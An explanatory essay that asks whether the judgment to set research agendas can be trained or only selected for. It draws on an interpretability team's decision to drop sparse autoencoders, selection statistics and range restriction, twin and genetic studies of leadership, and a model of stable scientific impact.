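# Whether research-leadership judgment can be trained or only selected for

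## What research-leadership judgment is and why the question is hard to test

Research-leadership judgment is the ability to choose problems, set a research agenda and steer other people's work when no one can yet check whether the choices are right. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy a group for years. A research lead sets the agenda and supervises the others working on it. In a university, the lead is usually a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads a laboratory or holds a grant and answers for its direction. Anyone who funds, hires or teaches researchers needs some view of where this judgment comes from, because money spent searching for the right people can't be used to train the people already there. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the question has become more pressing in AI alignment,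 the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He expects the returns to senior researchers who can set a direction to rise sharply as AI takes over the technical execution.

### A decision nobody could check

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had to decide whether to keep improving a method called the sparse autoencoder. The method represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at any moment, in the hope that each feature matches a concept a person could name. The team and much of the field had put a lot of effort into it. But they had no correct answers to check its results against, because nobody knows what a model's "true" features are or whether it has any.

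So Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples of the model's activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector built on a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training data. A detector built on about twenty features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

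The team moved its effort elsewhere. It did not consider this one result sufficient reason, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on neighbouring tasks, and the successes it knew of seemed mostly niche or contrived. It also conceded that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones, which is nearly all of what makes the decision difficult.

Peers disagreed at once. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a flawless sparse autoencoder might have lost this comparison, so the loss was little evidence about the method. He said the field had shown "bad judgement" in choosing its test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the experiment was one of several reasons and that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

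By December 2025 the team at Google DeepMind had gone further and given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of work with measurable practical benefits. That same month Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself, argued for continuing to pursue that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He pointed to circuits (the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour) far simpler than those researchers had found in 2022, but acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible.

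Later evidence has not settled whether dropping sparse autoencoders was good judgment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random versions score about as well as fully trained ones on four standard measures, which seems to count against the method. But *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page about a comic song on the quarrel, mentions a newer paper in which sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. Informed people still disagree about the decision, even though it concerned only one method and had an unusually clean experiment behind it.

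### The parts of the job

That decision took several abilities, and one person may not have them all. The team had to choose a problem by judging whether the method was worth years of work, design an experiment with a fair rival, and interpret the result, which meant deciding how much a loss on one task counts against a whole approach. It also had to know the field, because it drew on other groups' failures. Conviction, the willingness to back a direction through setbacks, mattered too. Gao kept backing his direction, while the DeepMind team gave up an approach it had favoured.

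Two more parts of research-leadership judgment have little to do with ideas. A research lead supervises people, some of whom will have built their skills around work the group is about to abandon. A lead also has to win money and staff, without which even the best-chosen agenda can't be carried out.

Researchers often call the first group of abilities "research taste," meaning the judgment used in open-ended decisions, from choosing a problem to interpreting an odd result. In 2025 Nanda divided it into four ingredients. Intuition is the quick sense that an idea is promising or that an anomaly is noise. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field's mechanisms, methods and known results, which lets a researcher explain why an intuition might be right and sometimes overrule it. The strategic picture covers what matters in the field, what others have tried and what an advance would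 make possible. The fourth ingredient is conviction, which he is wary of because, in his experience, people tend to acquire it well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

Nanda expects some of this judgment to develop much faster than the rest because researchers get more feedback on it. A researcher finds out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing. For example, someone who learns one useful lesson a week from experiments will have roughly 500 after ten years, while someone who takes up a new problem every eighteen months will have only six or seven lessons about choosing problems. Those few are also harder to interpret, because each outcome depends partly on luck, the quality of the work and what competitors did. A mentor can add to them by passing on lessons from problems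 the student never worked on.

Nanda's account draws on his experience as a supervisor and has no measurements behind it. He treats good judgment as a fairly general skill, so that improving one part of it helps the others, but he also warns that taste often carries over poorly from one field to another. These claims could both be partly true, but a funder who wants to move proven leaders into a new field would want to know how much of their judgment would carry over.

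Supervision and fundraising give a different kind of feedback. Staff complain or leave, and a grant panel returns a decision, often with comments. A lead can get a good deal of practice at both in a few years. But the panel's decision reflects what reviewers thought of the proposal, which is quite different from whether the research would have worked.

Evidence about one part of the job therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another. A course may make PIs better at running meetings without changing how well they choose problems. Citation counts reflect execution, funding and reputation as well as problem choice.

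Results can also exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose a project needs four good decisions in a row. A researcher who gets each one right 80% of the time will finish 41% of such projects, and one who gets each right 60% of the time will finish 13%. An observer who sees only this threefold difference in output could easily mistake a moderate difference in judgment for a difference in kind.

### Three positions, and three meanings of "you can't teach it"

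Nanda holds that judgment is largely learned, though talent also plays an important part. *reinforcement learning agency and taste*, an essay from 2026, supports this view with the argument that people acquire literary taste, mathematical aesthetics and scientific judgment from noisy, partial feedback, so the lack of clean answers in research need not prevent learning. The everyday evidence is that senior researchers seem to judge better than juniors who match them in technical skill. Selection could also explain this difference, because researchers with poor judgment may have left the field before becoming senior. The seniors would then look better as a group even if none of them had improved.

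The opposite view is that judgment is largely a stable trait, so a programme can select people who have it but can hardly create it. People who hold this view tend to point to how early some researchers stand out and how little visible effect years of instruction have had on others. Some of them have tried to teach it themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, for example, has written that he does not know how to train one ability he considers essential. One reply is that the instruction may have been poor, or too short for an ability with such slow feedback.

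The remaining position is that people differ in how much they gain from the same experience. Two researchers might have the same adviser and the same five failed projects, yet one comes out with a much better sense of what to try next while the other doesn't improve. If so, selection and training depend on each other. A programme should look for people who learn quickly, who aren't necessarily the people who already judge well. An average result could also hide most of the differences between participants. A course that raised half its participants by 0.6 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest would show an average gain of 0.3, although no participant gained that amount.

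Arguments between these camps often go wrong because people use the word "innate" for at least three separate claims. Calling a difference between people innate means that it comes from something they were born with. The usual evidence is heritability, the share of the differences within a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Heritability depends on the population and its circumstances, and it doesn't limit what a new kind of teaching could do. For example, height is highly heritable, yet average height rose a great deal as nutrition improved.

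"Stable by adulthood" describes when research judgment becomes hard to change, and a trait can be stable in this sense even if it is learned. An accent, for example, is entirely learned, yet most adults keep theirs for life. Research judgment could likewise come from a particular childhood or doctorate and be hard to change at thirty-five. A funder choosing among thirty-five-year-olds needs to know whether their judgment is stable, but doesn't need to know whether it is genetic.

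"Not teachable by known methods" is a claim about current teaching methods, and it would become false if somebody found one that works. It is also compatible with a great deal of learning, since ten years at the bench may produce an ability that no ten-week course can convey. Most bodies of evidence on research leadership bear on only one of these claims, but people regularly cite them in support of another.

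### What selection does to the numbers

Separating the effects of training from those of selection requires a few statistical ideas. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation), with negative values when one falls as the other rises. Its square is the share of variance explained, so if interview scores correlate 0.5 with later performance, they account for 25% of the variation in performance between people. Psychologists call the correlation between a selection measure and later performance the measure's validity. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.

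A training effect is the change that a programme, mentor or experience causes in a person. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that existed before the programme began, because of who got in. Alumni usually show both, and simply comparing alumni with everyone else can't separate them.

Suppose a fellowship for future research leads has 1,000 applicants and admits the 50 who score highest on some measure, perhaps a work sample or an interview. The measure correlates 0.5 with the ability the fellowship is meant to select for, which would be a good result for a selection tool. How much better than the pool are the 50?

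Animal and plant breeders worked out the answer long ago, since choosing parents for the next generation is the same problem. As *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* sets it out, the gain is the selection intensity times the correlation times the standard deviation of the thing one wants. With ability measured in standard deviations, that reduces to:

average gain = validity × selection intensity

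Selection intensity is how far the chosen people average above the pool on the selection measure. For a bell curve, it equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share admitted, here 0.103 / 0.05, or about 2.06. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives the same value, 2.063, for a breeder who keeps 5% of the animals. The 50 fellows therefore begin about 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03 standard deviations above the average applicant in ability. The 950 rejected applicants average 0.05 below the pool, so the gap between the groups is about 1.09.

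With a gap this large, a randomly chosen fellow will be more able than a randomly chosen rejected applicant about four times in five. In ten years the alumni will have achieved more than the people the fellowship turned down, and the fellowship could truthfully report this even if its programme had taught them nothing. If the programme had raised every fellow's ability by a respectable 0.3, the gap would be 1.39, and nearly four fifths of it would still come from selection.

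With a validity of 0.5, the same fellowship also rejects about 38 of the 50 ablest applicants. Some of them do very well elsewhere, so a famous reject doesn't prove that selection fails.

These figures assume bell curves. In the pig study, three traits had fatter tails than a bell curve, and their realised selection intensity was higher than the tabulated value. If research ability also has a fat tail, as many people suspect, the gain in the example could be larger.

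### How a good measure comes to look useless

Suppose the fellowship wants to know whether its selection measure worked. It has no outcome data for the applicants it rejected, so it checks whether the fellows with the highest entry scores did best afterwards.

All 50 fellows scored high, so their scores vary little. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives the breeders' formula for the variance left among the selected, 1 + k(t − k), where k is the selection intensity and t is the cut-off. With k at 2.06 and t at 1.64, the variance of the scores falls to 0.14 of its original value and the standard deviation to 0.37. Ability varies almost as much among the fellows as in the pool (a standard deviation of 0.89), because the measure never captured most of the differences in ability. The correlation between score and ability within the fellowship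 is then 0.5 × 0.37 / 0.89, or about 0.21, and the variance explained drops from 25% to 4%. With only 50 people, roughly seven cohorts in ten would show no statistically significant link.

This weakening is range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who had long before called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed. They also describe the standard correction, which goes back to Robert Thorndike. If r is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the admitted, the correlation in the whole pool is:

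u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

With r at 0.21 and u at 2.69 this returns the original 0.5. (The formula as their article prints it lacks the square on the u under the root, and would give 0.54.)

Real admissions are usually less selective than the example. Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, followed people who had sat one of two German medical admission tests. Those who went on to study medicine had scored 0.78 standard deviations higher than the other test-takers on one test and 0.68 higher on the other. On the first test, the correlation between admission score and the first state examination was 0.18 among the students and 0.26 after correction for range restriction. On the second, admission had hardly narrowed the range, and the correction raised the correlation only from 0.46 to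 0.48. Range restriction can lower the correlation for a good measure, but a low correlation may also mean that the measure is weak.

Corrections can also be too large. For decades, personnel psychologists applied large corrections to studies of employees who had not been hired using the measure being studied, and so overstated how well many hiring tests work.

Selecting on two criteria adds a further distortion. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a medical school that adds each applicant's test score to their school grade and admits the top fifth. The correlation between score and grade was 0.01 among applicants but −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone weak on one had to be strong on the other to get in. A fellowship that accepts people for strong engineering or original ideas should expect the same effect. Its mentors will notice that the good engineers have fewer ideas and may conclude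 that the two abilities conflict, when the admission rule produced the pattern.

The filtering also starts before anyone applies. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* notes that applicants have already selected themselves from a wider population, at a stage the selectors rarely see or control. Candidates to head a laboratory have completed a degree, a doctorate and usually some years of junior research. A trait that doesn't predict success among them may still have strongly affected who got that far.

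### What a fair test needs

A fair test of training needs a comparison group that differs from the trainees only in not having had the training. Near misses are a better comparison than the whole rejected pool, but they still differ from the fellows. In the example, the applicants ranked 51 to 100 average 0.72 standard deviations above the pool, so the fellows would lead them by 0.31 even with no teaching, about as much as a decent programme might add. Comparing only the people just on either side of the line shrinks that gap further but leaves very few people to compare. Shortlisting 100 applicants and drawing the 50 places by lot would remove this bias, but the groups would still be small. An 80% chance of detecting a training effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people in each group.

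Testing a selection measure requires admitting some people who did badly on it, which selectors dislike doing. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers in which people who had failed the theory test took the practical test anyway, so that the researchers could see how they would do.

The outcome measure has to reflect agenda-setting, and a larger sample would not ensure that. A place on a well-known fellowship brings money, contacts and a line on a CV, so even if places were assigned by lottery, the winners might publish more and get better jobs without judging any better than the losers. If we counted papers or grants, we would wrongly credit the training. We would have to examine which problems people took up, which they dropped and when, and whether those were good decisions given what anyone could have known at the time.

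Someone then has to grade the choices, which is hard because experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals on the same question was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% on judgments they felt strongly confident about, but was 49% on all judgments. Before discussion, agreement on strongly confident judgments was 59%. When a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others agreed 83% of the time, but that figure is based on only 19 comparisons.

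This evidence is limited. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and the proposals all came from a single model, so they may have been too alike to rank. A panel of veterans judging very different agendas might agree more. Even then, agreement would show only that the judges share a taste. Finding out whether that taste is good requires seeing how the research turns out.

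Judging how a research agenda turned out takes years, because the group has to pursue it, other people have to take it up or ignore it, and the results need time to hold up or fail. A follow-up after twelve months will mostly measure abilities with quick feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments, so a programme could do very well on it without having changed how anyone chooses problems. Five years is probably the minimum. Ten would be better, though by then the programme being tested will most likely have changed its curriculum, mentors and selection process.

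## Twin, genetic and personality studies of who becomes a leader

A sizeable scientific literature supports the belief that leaders are born. Most of the studies compare twins, and some newer ones search people's DNA. Nearly all of them measure who holds a leadership post, such as supervisor, manager or company president. None of the twin or genetic studies measures how well people choose research problems, so even their firmest results are only indirect evidence about research-leadership judgment.

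### How a twin study estimates heritability

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the difference to their greater genetic similarity.

The standard model splits the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the heritability. C is the share that comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' income or a common school. E covers everything else, including experiences only one twin had, luck and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have C and half of A:

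identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = A/2 + C

Subtracting one line from the other gives A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

For example, Zhang, Ilies and Arvey (2009), in *Beyond genetic explanations for leadership*, scored men from Minnesota on the leadership posts they had held. Among those who remembered relatively little support from their parents, the scores correlated 0.36 between identical twins and 0.18 between fraternal twins. So A is 2 × (0.36 − 0.18) = 0.36, C is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and E is the remaining 0.64.

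That calculation uses only 34 identical and 28 fraternal pairs, and its margin of error is about ±0.9, so it illustrates the method but provides almost no evidence about leadership. Small samples can even give impossible answers. Among the men who remembered a lot of conflict with their parents, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.06. The same arithmetic then gives A = 0.90 and C = −0.39, which is impossible because C is a share of the differences and can't be negative. Researchers normally fit the model to all their pairs together, which helps, but the estimates still have wide intervals.

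The method also assumes that the family environment makes fraternal twins as alike as it makes identical twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more similarly, or if identical twins copy each other's careers, the model counts the resulting resemblance as genetic.

### The estimates for holding a post

Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006), in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, surveyed male twins in Minnesota who were about 37 years old. They measured leadership by combining the highest supervisory post each man reported having held, from work group leader to president, with the number of professional associations in which he reported having served as a leader. Using 119 identical and 94 fraternal pairs, they estimated the heritability of this measure at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%. They found no detectable contribution from the environment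 that twins shared.

They said explicitly that they had not measured effectiveness. A vice-president got the same points whether he was good or bad at the job. Fewer than 3% of the men had a doctorate or a law or medical degree, so the sample can have included very few research leads.

Arvey, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *Developmental and Genetic Determinants of Leadership Role Occupancy Among Women*, repeated the analysis with 107 identical and 89 fraternal pairs of women, whose average age was 58. They estimated that genes accounted for 32% of the differences in leadership posts held, with an interval from 16% to 48%. They also asked the women which events or people had moved them into leadership. Experiences at work and in education, including training, mentors and earlier challenges on the job, still accounted for about 12% of all the differences after the researchers removed the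 genetic overlap, while family experiences accounted for none.

The 12% is weaker evidence for training than it looks. The question was about what had motivated a woman to take up leadership roles, so a woman who had never held one would have had little to tick. That alone would produce some correlation between the experiences women reported and the posts they had held. Promotion may also lead to training, since companies send their new managers on courses.

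*Born to lead?* (De Neve, Mikhaylov and colleagues, 2013) estimated the heritability of holding a supervisory role at 24%, using the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, which has followed a large group of young Americans since their school years. The 2010 draft reports the same figure from 560 twin pairs, more than twice as many as in either Minnesota sample.

Studies that ask people to describe their own leadership tend to give higher heritability estimates. *The heritability of emergent leadership* (2012) estimates heritability at 44% for women and 37% for men, based on how twins rated their own tendency to take the lead. An earlier study that Arvey and colleagues cite found 48% and 59% for two self-reported leadership styles. A heritable tendency to think well of oneself could account for part of these higher estimates, because confident people may rate themselves as leaders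 whether or not others follow them.

Measurement error, however, lowers the estimated genetic share. In the study of men, the researchers conservatively estimated that 55% of the variation in scores was reliable. If that were the true figure, genetic differences would account for 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%, of the reliable variation. So 30% isn't an upper limit on the genetic share, and much of the remaining 70% may be noise, which no programme could change.

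### The search for particular genes

Because a twin study can't identify the genes involved, De Neve and colleagues compared leaders and non-leaders on the available genetic markers. They reported a link between leadership and rs4950, a one-letter difference in CHRNB3, a gene that helps build a nerve-cell receptor for the chemical messenger acetylcholine. They found the link again in a separate American sample, the Framingham Heart Study. SNPedia, a wiki about genetic variants, lists the odds of holding a leadership post as about 1.5 times higher for people with two copies of the favourable version, and its editors know of no later replication.

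A much larger study has since made the finding hard to believe. Song, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, used data from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. They classified 248,640 people of European ancestry by occupation as leaders (about 17%) or non-leaders, and scored how much management each job involved. They then tested 9.8 million genetic variants across the genome for links with either measure.

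Nine variants passed the strict statistical threshold for such a search. One was linked to holding a leadership post and eight to how much management a person's job involves. None is rs4950, and none is on chromosome 8, where CHRNB3 is located. The sample included almost 43,000 leaders, so an effect as large as the original one should have been unmistakable. The two teams defined leadership differently, one by what people said about their jobs and the other by occupation codes, but that seems unlikely to hide so large an effect, so the original result was probably a false positive.

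Song and colleagues also found that all the common variants together explain between 3% and 9% of the differences in who holds a leadership post, far below the 30% from twin studies. Part of the gap may come from rare variants and from genes that act in combination, which their method misses. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability if identical twins lead more similar lives for non-genetic reasons.

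Prediction for an individual is even weaker. The researchers built a polygenic score, a weighted sum of the variants a person carries, and tested it on a separate group of UK Biobank participants. The score explained 0.04% of the differences in who was a leader, beyond what age and sex explained. The fifth of people with the highest scores had 22% higher odds of being leaders than the fifth with the lowest. If 16% of the lowest fifth were leaders, about 19% of the highest fifth would be.

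An extra 0.04% of variance explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02. A fellowship that used such a score to admit the top 5% of its applicants would gain roughly 0.02 × 2.06, or 0.04 standard deviations, in whatever leads people to hold leadership posts, compared with the gain of 1.03 standard deviations from using the interview in the earlier example.

The same data give some idea of what an inherited tendency to lead consists of. A genetic correlation measures how far two traits are associated with the same genetic variants. Holding a leadership post had a genetic correlation of 0.53 with income, 0.40 with willingness to take risks, 0.20 with intelligence and 0.11 with height. Height may help a person get promoted, but it probably doesn't help them decide whether to abandon a failing method.

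### How genetic influence changes over a career

Each of these estimates describes people at one point in their lives. Florczak, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in the heritability of leadership role occupancy*, followed 1,079 Danish twin pairs for ten years and recorded three times who held a leadership post. Genetic differences mattered more as the twins grew older.

They suggest that Danish conditions limit genetic influence in early adulthood. Education is free, and entering the labour market has costs for everyone, so a young person strongly inclined to lead may have little opportunity to do so. With more years at work, people find out whether they like being in charge, employers find out whether they are good at it, and those inclined to lead increasingly end up in leadership posts.

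Heritability is the share of total variation that comes from genetic differences, so it can rise when other sources of variation shrink. Suppose genetic differences contribute 20 units of variation and everything else contributes 80, which makes heritability 20%. If everything else falls to 40 units, perhaps because luck in finding a first job matters less, heritability rises to 33% although the genetic contribution is unchanged.

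The American estimates loosely fit this pattern, rising from 24% among people mostly in their late twenties to 30% at 37 and 32% at 58. But the intervals overlap a great deal and the measures differ, so the ordering could easily be chance. *The heritability of emergent leadership* is evidence against a general rule, because it found that genetic influence changed with age only among women, and was highest in middle age and lowest among the oldest. The Danish study has the advantage of following the same people, but it can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of changes in the Danish labour market over the same decade.

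Florczak and colleagues conclude that experiences could have a disproportionate effect on early advancement, when people get their first posts. If those posts teach people to lead and make the next post easier to get, a programme for people in their twenties might do more good than the same programme fifteen years later. This is plausible, but the results also fit a less encouraging explanation. If people increasingly sort themselves by inclination, some who got an early post through luck or support may later drift out of leadership, and the early advantage would fade. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give early posts to only some people, ideally chosen by lot, and see who was still leading well ten years later.

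Some other evidence suggests that early experience affects who becomes a leader. The 2014 review *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior* describes research in which authoritative parenting and childhood rule-breaking remained linked to holding leadership posts in adulthood after researchers controlled for genetic effects. It also mentions an unpublished study in which leadership experience in high school changed how strongly genes affected leadership at work.

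Zhang and colleagues looked for the same kind of interaction with family background. In their model, the genetic share was 76% for men from families of low social status, 18% for those from average families and 1% for those from high-status families. They argue that a rich environment can make up for a weaker disposition, while people with little support have to rely on the disposition they were born with.

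The correlations don't support such a large difference. The simple formula gives a genetic share of 28% in families below the average status and 22% in those above it. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.40 in high-status families and 0.19 in low-status ones. The first correlation should have been close to zero if genes and shared upbringing contributed almost nothing in high-status families, as the model implies. With only 170 pairs in total, the headline figures probably reflect the model more than real differences between the families.

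### Getting the post and doing the job well

Personality research separates two often-confused outcomes, leader emergence and leadership effectiveness, more clearly than the twin studies do. Leader emergence means that others see a person as a leader or give them a leading role. Leadership effectiveness is how well someone performs in the role, which researchers usually measure by asking superiors or subordinates.

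*Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) combined 222 correlations from 73 samples. Extraversion had the strongest overall correlation with leadership, at 0.31, followed by conscientiousness at 0.28 and openness to experience at 0.24. Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, correlated at −0.24. Each trait explains less than 10% of the differences in leadership between people.

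The traits associated with being chosen as a leader differ somewhat from those associated with leading well. Conscientiousness correlated 0.33 with emergence as a leader but only 0.16 with effectiveness. Agreeableness had almost no relation to emergence, at 0.05, but correlated 0.21 with effectiveness. Openness was the exception, at 0.24 for both. A selection panel that relies on who comes across as a leader will therefore give too little weight to some qualities that matter in the job. Effectiveness ratings are also imperfect, because subordinates may rate a boss more highly just for being likeable. Experiments that move managers between comparable teams and measure output avoid this problem.

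Intelligence predicts leadership only weakly. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Even the higher figure explains only 7% of the differences in leadership. Most of the evidence comes from settings where technical judgment matters less than it does in a laboratory, so intelligence could be more important for choosing research problems. But people with doctorates vary less in intelligence, so the observed correlation among them would probably still be small.

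Data from the Minnesota twins link personality to the genetic findings. The men had completed a personality questionnaire about six years before the leadership survey. Those who scored high on social potency (being forceful, persuasive and fond of taking charge) tended to have held higher posts, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation for achievement, which covers hard work and persistence, was 0.17. Arvey and colleagues estimated that 24% of the genetic influence on holding a post overlapped with the genetic influence on social potency, and 42% with that on achievement. They could not establish whether the genes acted through personality. Persistence might well help a researcher complete an agenda, but forcefulness could just as easily help a research lead prolong a bad one.

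McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) came much closer to research leadership in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* They used a 1992 survey of 714 first- and second-year graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at American universities ranked in the top fifteen for their field. Twenty-five years later, they looked up the students' careers. They counted as leaders those who had become, for example, full professors at research-intensive universities, chief executives of technical companies or senior figures in government science.

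The future leaders already showed small to medium differences from their classmates in interests, values and personality at the start of graduate school. They were also more focused on their careers, preferring to work longer hours and later doing so. This is good evidence that differences visible at about twenty-five predict who will lead in science, even within an already selective group. Because everyone in the group was highly selected, the evidence can't show how much ability matters in the wider population.

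It is much less clear that the survey picked up early signs of good judgment. Becoming a full professor depends partly on choosing good problems, but also on stamina, funding and wanting the job. Someone with excellent taste in problems who preferred a forty-hour week would have been more likely to end up among the non-leaders. The students also had most of their doctoral training ahead of them, and that training could have contributed a great deal to their later success.

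### Why heritable does not mean untrainable

As the example of height showed, a heritable trait can still change a great deal. The 30% figure therefore does not mean that any part of leadership cannot be trained. Twin studies calculate heritability from correlations, which depend on how people compare with one another and not on their average level. If everyone in the Minnesota study had taken a course that improved their leadership by half a standard deviation, both twin correlations, and therefore the heritability, would have stayed the same.

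Heritability would change little even if only some people took the course. If half the population, chosen at random, took it, the total variation would grow by about 6%, and heritability would fall from 30% to 28%. No twin study of leadership is large enough to detect that difference, so a course that worked very well could be in wide use without a detectable effect on heritability estimates.

Genetic influence can also work through learning. In the study of women, about 31% of the variation in reported work experience was associated with genetic differences. Arvey and colleagues suggest that people with a taste for leading may look for demanding jobs, and that bosses who notice the taste may give them more chances to practise. Twin models attribute all of this to genes, including whatever the person learned in those jobs. Yet an employer might get much the same result by offering the jobs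 to people who would never have asked for them. About half of the genetic influence on the women's posts overlapped with the genetic influence on the work and family experiences they reported, so this route could be important, although the overlap doesn't show whether the posts or the experiences came first.

It is also a mistake, and at least as common a one, to assume that whatever isn't genetic can be taught. Arvey and colleagues take the large non-genetic share as grounds for investing more in leadership development, and in the study of men they read it as a sign that people are malleable. But that share includes measurement error, illness, a boss who happened to retire at the right moment and many other things that nobody can teach. The environment the twins shared, which would include their school and their parents' advice, made no detectable difference. That may be because samples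 of around 200 pairs are poor at detecting such effects, but the result still doesn't support the case for training. Heritability can't show whether a particular programme works, since a programme could succeed with a heritability of 80% or fail with a heritability of 10%.

Arvey and colleagues point out that twins would also make good controls in a trial of leadership training, with one twin taking the course and the other not. If a coin toss decided which twin went, neither genes nor upbringing could explain a difference between the two groups afterwards. If outcomes correlate 0.3 between identical twins, detecting a training effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 120 pairs, or 240 people instead of the 350 that an ordinary trial needs. Such a trial would be feasible for managers in a country with a large twin registry, but almost certainly not for research leads, because both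 twins in every pair would have to be plausible candidates to run a research group.

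## Whether a scientist's impact is a fixed personal trait

A scientist's papers are better evidence about research-leadership judgment than the job titles counted in twin studies, because every paper began with somebody choosing a problem. If some people consistently choose better problems, other scientists should use their work more, and if people get better at choosing with practice, their later papers should have more impact than their early ones. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked for both patterns in thousands of careers. They found large, lasting differences between scientists but no sign that experience raised the impact of their papers. Their study is probably the strongest statistical case for a stable trait.

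They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years. Their main analysis covers 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They also checked the results in six other fields, including biology and economics.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. When the researchers shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, the timing of the biggest hits looked the same. Citations didn't rise across the papers published before a hit, and they didn't stay higher for the papers that followed.

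Anyone who believes that judgment grows with practice has to explain why a scientist's impact doesn't grow with it. Other changes may offset the improvement. A physicist of fifty may choose better problems than she did at thirty but have much less time for each, and leave most of the work to students who are still learning.

### Separating the scientist from luck

To explain the differences between people, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model:

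citations = Q × p

Each scientist has a number, Q, that stays the same for their whole career. The other factor, p, is luck, and each paper's p is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. In effect, a scientist picks a project of unknown potential and multiplies that potential by Q.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of a paper's citations is log Q + log p. Over many papers the luck averages out to a known value, which for these physicists is 0.92 in natural logarithms. Subtracting it leaves the scientist's own contribution:

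Q = e^(average log citations − 0.92)

Suppose Ana has written five papers (too few for a real estimate), with 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 citations. The logarithms of these counts average 2.78, so her Q is e^1.86, or about 6.4. Ben's five papers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 200 citations. Their logarithms average 1.70, which gives him a Q of about 2.2. Ben has 210 citations to Ana's 87, yet his Q is only a third of hers. The model attributes his 200-citation paper to a p of about 92, compared with a typical value of 2.5.

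Averaging logarithms may underrate Ben because it rewards consistency, which a funder who wants breakthroughs may not value. If he deliberately takes on projects that usually fail but occasionally matter a great deal, one success in five could be a sign of excellent judgment.

The model can also be used to estimate how much a publication record reveals about a scientist's Q. Among the physicists, the variance of log Q was 0.21 and the variance of log p was 0.93. Differences in Q therefore explain 0.21 / 1.14, or about 18%, of the variation between individual papers, and luck explains the rest. Differences in Q would explain 82% of the variation in scientists' averages if each had twenty papers, but only 40% if each had three. Candidates for a first job as a research lead often have closer to three papers than twenty.

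Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the model to 28 creative fields. They estimated a smaller role for luck in science, from 52% of the variation in theoretical computer science to 56% in astronomy. Range restriction may explain part of the difference, because the physicists all had careers of at least twenty years and so probably differed less in Q than scientists in general.

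### How stable Q is and what it predicts

Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each and calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of their records. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce.

This is good evidence against large changes in many people, but the test would miss smaller ones. The model's variances imply that the Q of someone with 50 papers would have to rise by about 70% before the change could be distinguished from luck. If half the physicists had improved by 0.3 standard deviations, the share outside the range expected by chance would have risen only from 5% to about 6.5%. The researchers also tracked Q through each career in windows of thirty papers and found no systematic drift. That counts against general improvement, though some people could still have improved while others declined.

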